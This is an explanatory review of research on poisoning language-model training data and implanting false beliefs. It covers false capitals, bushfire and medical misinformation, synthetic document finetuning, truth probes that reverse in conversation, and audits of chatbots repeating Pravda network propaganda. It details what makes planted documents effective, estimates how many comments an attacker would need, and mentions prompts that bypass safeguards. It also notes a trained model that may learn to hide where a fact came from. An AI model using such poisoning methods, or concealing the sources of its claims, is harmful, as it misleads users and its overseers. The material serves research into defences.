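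When Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify false answers, versions from early in training gave coherent but false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. Later versions kept the false answers but produced repetitive fragments instead of reasons. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell sharply, though they fell much less for a model trained only on true passages. The sharp drop seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the training doesn't degrade overall performance.

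### From a false answer to a wrong decision

In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a false answer carries over into a decision that depends on it, since a person may use a fact without asking for it directly. They further trained eight models on text that included 1,000 statements per country giving the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

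They then used the models in a game. Eight cards each show a city, and one of the cities is the capital of a given country. The model never sees all the cards together. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed program picks the card that best fits the answers. The program can correct one wrong answer. Its rule never changes, so its choice changes only if the model's answers do.

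The table shows results for six of the models. "Direct question" is the share of direct tests in which the false capital scored higher than the true one.

| Model | Direct question, false training | False capital chosen in game, true training | False capital chosen in game, false training | Correct capital chosen in game, true training | Correct capital chosen in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
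| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

In the direct test, the attack appeared to have almost completely replaced the true capitals, but in the game, most models still led the program to the right city most of the time. A model that has learned to complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" may not use that answer when asked whether the capital is one of four cities. The program's error correction doesn't fully explain the gap. On individual questions with different answers for the true and false capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers matched the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27%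 to 29% for models trained on true statements.

Training on false claims also caused mistakes with no obvious link to the planted capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so it often led the program to a third city. This can happen when some of the model's answers fit Paris, others fit Berlin, and a third city's card best matches the mixture.

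A model that answered correctly when asked directly could still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, though less strongly than before training. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the right capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such games for the next size up.

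Tian and Rizoiu also compared scores with written answers. In three model families, some answers stated the false capital even though the true one scored higher. They found no answers that stated the true capital when the false one scored higher. A score that compares only two options can therefore miss false statements, as well as exaggerate an attack's success.

### Bushfires, arrests and the number 183

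The second half of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. A police update had reported legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on unrelated text, and repeated each kind of training three times. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text.

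They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, in 12 prompts that never stated the false claim. The models described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Of the 15 false answers, 13 were responses to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson.

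Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15. To test the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote new training passages that changed only one of them. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led the models to claim arson arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave 183 but described the legal action as charges led the models to give 183 in 42% of answers and never to claim arrests.

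The effect on decisions was less clear. The researchers asked the models how many people were charged and checked whether the answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is above neither. Late in training, models trained on the false posts were wrong in 86 of 96 checks, but models trained on unrelated text were also wrong in 68, so most of the errors would have occurred without the false posts.

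### Trying to undo the damage

Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations removed most of the effect that Graf and colleagues measured in their larger models, but further training doesn't always help. Tian and Rizoiu continued to train poisoned Qwen models on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the models then gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. A model that learned a false claim from many repeated statements may keep it unless later text contradicts it.

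Training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests. But the program then picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

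The poisoned models' yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The models had not gone back to the false capitals, since the program picked those on only 25 of 825 boards. Accuracy in the game after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. The severe failure shows that a model can give a corrected answer and still have lasting damage, but it comes from three runs of one model, which is too little evidence to say that this usually happens.

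General knowledge tests are a poor way to detect such an attack. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A copy trained on true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than the one trained on false capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of the decline came from further training on a narrow subject rather than from the false statements.

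### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues (2025), at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, measured harmful replies rather than the answer to a particular question. They planted medical misinformation in a widely used training set and trained models on it. When the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, harmful replies to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The models' scores on standard language tests didn't change.

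According to Tian and Rizoiu, clinicians assessed harm by judging passages the models had written, without knowing which model wrote each one. This method is closer to what matters to a patient than comparing two fixed replies, and it also captures false statements that the attacker didn't specify. But it doesn't measure how often a model repeated any one planted claim, so the 4.8% can't be compared with the preference scores in the other studies.

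The team also built a defence that checks a model's replies against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 85.7%. Because the defence checks what the model writes, it works whether a falsehood came from the weights or from a document. It needs a reliable, up-to-date database, which exists for much of medicine but not for most subjects people ask about.

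*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues (2025) reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor during pre-training, whatever the size of the model or its training set. Graf and colleagues use this result to judge how practical an attack through comments would be. At their estimated rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting.

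But a false belief may be harder to install than that backdoor, which made the model malfunction in response to a trigger. A trigger can be a phrase that hardly ever appears elsewhere, so only the planted documents teach the model how to respond to it. If the planted documents instead claim that Mont Blanc is 5,100 metres high, the model also learns from every page that gives the right height. A larger training set contains more of those pages, so an attacker would probably need more false documents.

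A rough comparison of results from Graf and colleagues suggests that the amount of planted text may matter more than its share for product preferences too. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The effects were similar even though the larger model's planted share was ten times smaller.

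That doesn't mean 250 comments would be enough. At roughly 50 tokens each, they would total about 12,500 tokens, less than half the smallest amount in the experiment. At the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 comments, and its preference had shifted by only 2.3 points after fine-tuning. Getting 10,000 comments into the training data would take attempts on nearly 8 million pages.

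Product comparisons also have no settled answer for the planted text to overturn. To find out whether a small, fixed number of documents can plant a false fact, researchers would have to vary the number of true documents about the same fact while keeping the number of false ones constant. None of these studies did this during pre-training. Churina and colleagues' results suggest that true text would make a large difference, so 250 documents would be most likely to work on an obscure subject that few other pages cover. A change in the model's answer would not show how deeply it had learned the claim. Researchers study that with synthetic document finetuning, which trains models on generated documents written as though a false fact were true.

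## Whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief

A chatbot that gives Mont Blanc's height as 5,100 metres may treat the figure as a fact, or it may only be repeating a document or following a user's instructions. The difference shows in its later answers. If it treats the figure as a fact, it should also overestimate the climb from Chamonix and defend the figure when a user objects. Otherwise, it may drop the figure as soon as someone asks whether it is true.

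Models can repeat claims that they would label false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and told them to turn each list into sentences, using only the supplied data. Some lists were accurate, some contained real but incorrect names or dates, and some contained invented ones. In a separate task, the models classified each list as factual, counterfactual or fictional.

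Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithfully the sentences matched the lists. The two largest models scored 4.94 out of 5 on lists they had classified as factual and 4.92 on lists they had classified as counterfactual. Across all nine models, lists that were actually counterfactual scored only 0.049 points lower than accurate ones. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found a gap of 0.177, but it agreed less well with human raters.

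In one of the exceptions, a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The models' classifications are also weak evidence of what they knew, because even the best model classified only 54.2% of lists correctly, and guessing would get about a third right. Still, the larger models' faithfulness to a text is a very poor guide to whether they would call it true.

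### Belief depth and its three tests

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed a measure called belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pre-training. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a known truth.

One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested related reasoning by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked the model to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for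 four turns.

The internal test uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many statements that they know to be true or false, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that separates the two groups. A common kind calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. If the result for "Mont Blanc is 5,100 metres high" is close to 1, the model's activations for that statement resemble those for the true examples more than those for the false ones.

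That resemblance may have nothing to do with truth, because the true statements used to fit the probe could share some other property, such as sounding likely. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then compared three methods.

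The simplest method was prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (the instructions that an operator places before a conversation), and the researchers used the most effective one. The second method, AlphaEdit, edits selected weights directly so that the model links a subject to something new, such as cake baking to 450°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all presented the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

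Prompting and SDF both led the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks. AlphaEdit did not, and it often implanted one detail without its consequences. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the SDF models usually kept it and often tried to convince their opponent. A language model graded all these answers, and the researchers left out any it labeled ambiguous.

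SDF worked least well on facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but labelled the law false when asked to check a text that stated it. There is no simple answer to whether the model believed the law, which is a good reason to treat belief as a matter of degree.

Extra time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question what they already believe.

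The internal tests were less clear. A standard truth probe, fitted on general knowledge questions, classified most of the false claims as true after either prompting or SDF. The probe therefore did not distinguish claims that a model dropped under pressure from those it kept.

The researchers then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and fitted probes specifically to tell false from true. They tested each probe on a subject they had not used to fit it. The table shows the results for SDF.

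| Kind of false fact | Example | False facts the probes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | All |
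| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | All |

Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe's ability to detect an implanted falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Their generated documents used words that express surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that difference. But the results suggest that a plausible falsehood about a recent event can become indistinguishable from real knowledge, at least to a simple probe.

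### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues also tested which revisions to the training documents affected belief. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact clearly. Making the documents look realistic mattered much less. The sources' apparent credibility made no difference, since the results stayed the same when the researchers replaced invented experts with famous ones or removed the names.

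Varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased its use of the fact in related tasks. This may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models, which learned false capitals from short statements, gave those capitals when asked directly but mostly did not act on them in the card game.

Warnings had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In one version, the notice also listed the false parts. When asked about these documents, the model easily recognised that they were unreliable, but the notices weakened its belief in only the most obvious errors. The only training that did not produce belief used conversations in which an instruction told the model to pretend that the false claim was true. When the researchers removed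 the instruction, the model gave the correct answer again. They suggest that this training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

These results would encourage someone planning to poison training data, but the method needs a lot of text. A false fact typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The documents also made up half of a short final round of training, so there was little other text to dilute them. Someone who posts comments on web pages cannot make their text so large a share of a training round.

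### False facts that exist only in the prompt

SDF needs a separate round of training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked section of its system prompt. They wanted to reduce the training needed to study how models behave under false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Before each document, they put its fact in the marked section of the system prompt. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

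The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in its reasoning. On simple questions, the untrained model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

In a smaller test with 80 facts, the untrained model went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8%. In tasks that required related reasoning, it nearly always named the prompt as its source when it used the false fact.

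A model can name a source without doubting it, just as people cite atlases they trust. A low belief rate therefore shows that the model treated the fact as something it had been given, but not whether it accepted the fact. The push-back test is better evidence of acceptance. A model passed only if it endorsed the false fact at the start and again after two objections. The untrained model passed in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models that had learned a fact through SDF kept endorsing it even more often.

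The method may work less well on larger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B's answers followed about 90% of the false facts, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because its answers kept citing where the facts came from. These citations are useful because they let users check the source.

### Looking for signs of falsehood inside the model

Sutradhar and Roger also needed a measure that did not depend on what the model wrote. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that maps activations in a model's middle layers to the words they make the model more likely to produce. They took the ten highest-ranked words at each of these layers and counted how many meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count just after each model had read the fact in its prompt.

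| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | True | 0.007 |
| Untrained | False | 0.534 |
| SDF model | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF model | A false fact it did not learn | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe prompted facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe prompted facts | False | 0.013 |

The untrained model apparently represented the false facts as false, even though it sometimes used them in its answers. The model trained to believe prompted facts showed almost no sign of representing them as false.

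But part of the drop occurred because training also made the models less likely to register other false statements. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt outside the marked section, the count fell from 1.74 for the untrained model to between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. The count also did not predict which facts the trained model would defend against objections, with a correlation of 0.03.

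In a further stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a false fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the model may only have learned to hide where the fact came from. They warn that training against their own measure makes its results harder to trust. The lens is a partial check because it played no part in the reward. It still found few falsity words after this stage, and the model defended a fact less often when the lens found more of them (a correlation of −0.37).

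### Truth readings that change during a conversation

The two studies seem to disagree about prompted facts. The standard probe that Slocum and colleagues used classified most of them as true, but the Jacobian lens showed an untrained model registering them as false. The studies used different models and different prompts. One used the most persuasive of 20 prompts, and the other usually used a single sentence. Another possible explanation is that the probe detected what the model was about to say instead of what it took to be true.

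Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found evidence for that confusion. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations to distinguish right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe classified the wrong answers as factual and the right ones as non-factual.

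They refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that this instruction alone would no longer reverse it, and tried longer conversations. They summarised the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the right answer, and a⁻ is the wrong one. The sum runs over all the questions. The margin is positive when the probe mostly identifies right and wrong answers correctly, and negative when it reverses them.

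In one conversation, the script had the model make claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declare itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for basic science. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role in the conversation about chakras rather than changing its beliefs. When a script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that were clearly fictional had much less effect.

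*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related weakness in these probes. If researchers fit a probe only on honest answers, the model's answer is always the correct one, so the probe may learn to detect what the model says rather than what is true. When the model later lies, the probe can mark the false answer as true even though the model still represents the truth. The paper recommends fitting probes on both honest and deceptive examples where researchers have them. This probably helps, but Lampinen and colleagues fitted their second probe on examples that included deliberately wrong answers, and its readings still reversed.

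A false web page might shift a probe's readings in the same way, though these experiments used conversations and stories instead of search results. If so, an operator who relied on a truth probe to catch planted claims could miss the most effective ones.

### Traces left by finetuning

When a false fact is in the weights, researchers can look for evidence of it even in text on other subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 unrelated pieces of text before and after finetuning, and calculated

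δ = h(after) − h(before)

where h is again the list of activations. They averaged this difference over the texts at each of the first five tokens, and translated the averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary".

Researchers gave an AI agent results from activation differences and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models after asking each at most five questions. Without the activation differences, an agent that could ask 50 questions did so for only 39%.

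This would probably not detect poisoned web data, however. An investigator would need a copy of the model from before the suspect training. The traces also faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data. When ordinary text made up half the data, the agents' average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. Planted pages would make up a far smaller share of a real training set.

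Sutradhar and Roger found a different side effect of SDF. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average 0.8% probability of being real, while the average for 25 models that had each learned one false fact through SDF was 34.3%. The trained models' confidence in real things did not fall. Training on one well-documented fiction apparently made the models more willing to accept others.

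### Whether removing the planted text restores the answer

SDF, weight editing, and Sutradhar and Roger's training are research methods for implanting beliefs, and none of these studies reports their use in an attack. The researchers controlled the training directly, while an attacker who plants a web page does not. But the experiments help predict what should happen when an operator removes a false claim.

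A claim that exists only in the context should stop affecting the model's answers in a new conversation that doesn't include it, even if the model had defended the claim as its own knowledge. With the training settings that Sutradhar and Roger chose, their model believed false facts when the prompt included them. When the prompt left them out, the model was no more likely to give the false answers than the untrained model. When Sutradhar and Roger made larger adjustments to the weights at each training step, the model gave the false answers even without the facts in the prompt.

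Starting a new conversation is safer than removing a false page partway through one, which may not be enough because the model's earlier replies still contain the false claim. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, replies written by a different model could shift the readings, so even text the model didn't produce can have this effect.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a test that an operator could adapt. The same model sees only the original question and its final answer, without the earlier instructions or reasoning, and judges whether the answer is true. The score is

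P(True) = p(T) / (p(T) + p(F))

where p(T) and p(F) are the probabilities that the model gives to words meaning "true" and "false". If a chatbot has just said that Mont Blanc is 5,100 metres high and the score for that answer is low, the figure probably came from the context. A high score is harder to interpret. The false figure may be in the weights, or the model may know too little about the mountain to reject a plausible height.

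If the claim is in the model's weights, deleting the source documents won't remove it. Arguing with the model may not help either, since most of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) survived both argument and extra reasoning. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

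## Observations of deployed chatbots and search tools

Someone who sees a commercial chatbot give Mont Blanc's height as 5,100 metres has only the question, the answer and sometimes a few links. These often don't show whether the figure came from a search, a stored memory or training, or whether the chatbot produced the error without any attack. Researchers who implant a false fact in a model know which text the model was given, because they supplied it.

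Journalists, academics and a company that rates news sites have tested public chatbots for planted claims, mostly Russian propaganda. Chatbots repeated false claims in a third of their answers in one test from early 2025, but in a twentieth in another from the same period.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network started in April 2022 and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

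The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studied the network, concluded that its operators were probably writing for AI models instead of people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The small readership fits that explanation, but would also fit a cheap automated operation that had failed to find readers. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that he hoped for this, but doesn't show that it happened.

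NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. In the "innocent" prompt, NewsGuard asked about the claim neutrally. In the "leading" prompt, it asked for details as if the claim were true. In the "malign" prompt, it tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

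One question was why Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He hadn't, and the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Four repeated another claim, based on a staged video, that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

One chatbot cited a Pravda article about the effigy dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. It is very unlikely that the model was trained on an article that recent, so the chatbot almost certainly found it through a search.

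Most of the false answers are harder to trace. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. The chatbots may have retrieved a Pravda page without linking to it, or found the claim elsewhere, since the network mostly copies other outlets. They may also have repeated the premise of a leading question without retrieving any page.

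NewsGuard's published method doesn't include a comparison that would show how much difference the network made, such as a test of equally obscure false claims that no website had published. If chatbots had accepted those claims just as often, the network would explain little of the result.

The evidence in NewsGuard's audit points mainly to retrieval, but some press reports treated it as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet, reported that Pravda articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard is partly responsible for the confusion, because it opens its report by accusing the network of infiltrating "retrieved data" but later explains how false text could influence training. Two of the ten chatbots cited no sources. Their answers might have revealed more about training, but NewsGuard didn't publish results for individual chatbots.

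### A second audit with a much lower rate

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They wrote 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

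Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referenced Pravda sites, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between chatbots. Almost all the references to Pravda came from Copilot, so it must have referred to the network in roughly 30% of its 104 answers. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which accounts for 14 of the 21 false answers.

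### Where the gap comes from

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as false | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked or referred to Pravda sites | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits differ much less in how often Pravda sites appeared than in how often the chatbots repeated false claims, so differences in retrieval probably explain only a small part of the gap in repetition rates.

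The malign prompts may explain more. They made up a third of NewsGuard's test, and when a chatbot produces propaganda on request, neither the chatbot nor the user has been misled. If a chatbot repeated false claims in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 20% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones, its average would be 33%, but someone who asked an innocent question would get a false answer only 10% of the time. NewsGuard didn't report its results by type of prompt, so the real figures could be very different. The malign prompts don't account for all the false answers, because the questions about Truth Social and the effigy were not malign and produced ten between them.

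The two teams also scored cautious answers differently. NewsGuard counted a reply that repeated a claim but advised caution as misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. About ten of their answers presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", answers that NewsGuard might have scored as false. Adding those ten would raise their rate only from 5% to 7.5%, though there may have been other cautious answers that didn't mention Pravda.

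Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting claims even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. That seems only partly fair, since NewsGuard's scoring rules classify an answer as a "debunk" if it labels the claim as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts is stronger, because others can't repeat the test without them.

The three easy prompts in the second audit explain little of the gap between the two rates, because even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten prompts, the rate for those would be 6.6%. The choice of chatbots may matter more, since NewsGuard tested six that the second audit left out. The companies had also had about seven weeks to respond to NewsGuard's findings. The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributed, and neither figure measures how often chatbots repeat propaganda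 in general.

### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues think that gaps in reliable coverage explain their results better than manipulation does. These gaps, called data voids, are topics with so little reliable material that a few false pages dominate a search. For example, a made-up story about a laboratory in Armenia may appear only on the sites that spread it. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it also affects chatbots that answer from search results.

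The references to Pravda fit this pattern. Of the 34 references, 14 came in response to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 in response to prompts based on details from Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims referred to Pravda, but three prompts are a small sample, and most of those answers were near-repeats of one another.

The result is good evidence about retrieval but little evidence about training, because a link shows that a chatbot found a page through search. If false text had changed a model's weights, the model would give false answers without linking to that text. In this audit, 17 of the 21 false answers didn't use a Pravda link for support, but they could have come from other websites, from training or from the model's own invention. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause because several chatbots gave false answers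 to the same prompts. But the prompts contained the false claims, so different chatbots could have agreed with them independently.

A data void and a deliberate attack can occur together, because a void lets a false page succeed whatever the motive for publishing it, and "grooming" refers to that motive. An attacker who understood search would target voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin articles whether or not other media cover the subject. An operation aimed at voids would probably be more selective. This is a reasonable argument about how the network works, but indiscriminate publishing on this scale will still fill some voids.

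Publishers can create voids unintentionally. NewsGuard found in another report that 67% of the top news sites asked AI chatbots not to use their pages, which may leave the chatbots with worse sources. Having fewer genuine pages could also make planted ones more effective, since in the laboratory experiments on retrieval, a planted document changed fewer answers as the number of genuine documents grew.

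False claims can also reach a chatbot through a more respectable site. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence campaigns, reported that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X cite Pravda sites. A chatbot that reads one of those articles may link only to Wikipedia, in which case an auditor who counts Pravda links would miss the connection. The claim could also enter a model's training data through the same article.

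### Blocking a source

A chatbot's behavior after its developer blocks a site can help show where its answers come from. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. This strongly suggests that the answers came from retrieval, because Copilot changed its sources without needing new weights. It also shows that blocking one group of websites has limited effect when the same operators publish elsewhere.

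The timing is less certain than that account suggests. When Alyukov and colleagues tested Copilot in late April, it still produced nearly all the references to Pravda in their study. Microsoft may have fixed the answers to particular questions or blocked only some of the network's addresses, but an outsider can't tell which.

The Decoder also reported that six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated claim about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The claim originated with the Pravda network. Perplexity cited social media posts as its sources, which suggests that it retrieved the claim, but these citations don't explain the other chatbots' answers.

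In a more recent test, the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, which named the Pravda network as a source in two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. NDR's journalist still concluded that the network's German site, which has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, was meant mainly for chatbots. The low number of references suggests that the operators often fail to achieve this purpose.

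### Later audits and a comparison with search

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on ten false claims in the news for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, compared with 33% in the March 2025 audit. The difference doesn't show that chatbots had improved, because the earlier audit used only claims from the Pravda network, while the January test covered false claims on controversial topics in general.

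A separate NewsGuard audit of Claude gives a better idea of what an ordinary user might see, because it asked about pro-Kremlin falsehoods "in the voice of typical users". Claude repeated them 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. The citations suggest that the falsehoods most likely came from retrieved pages. However, Claude could have started from the claim and then searched for pages to support it, which would produce the same finished answer.

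These rates mean little unless we know how often people would meet the same falsehoods in an ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides that comparison. Working with NewsGuard, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026).

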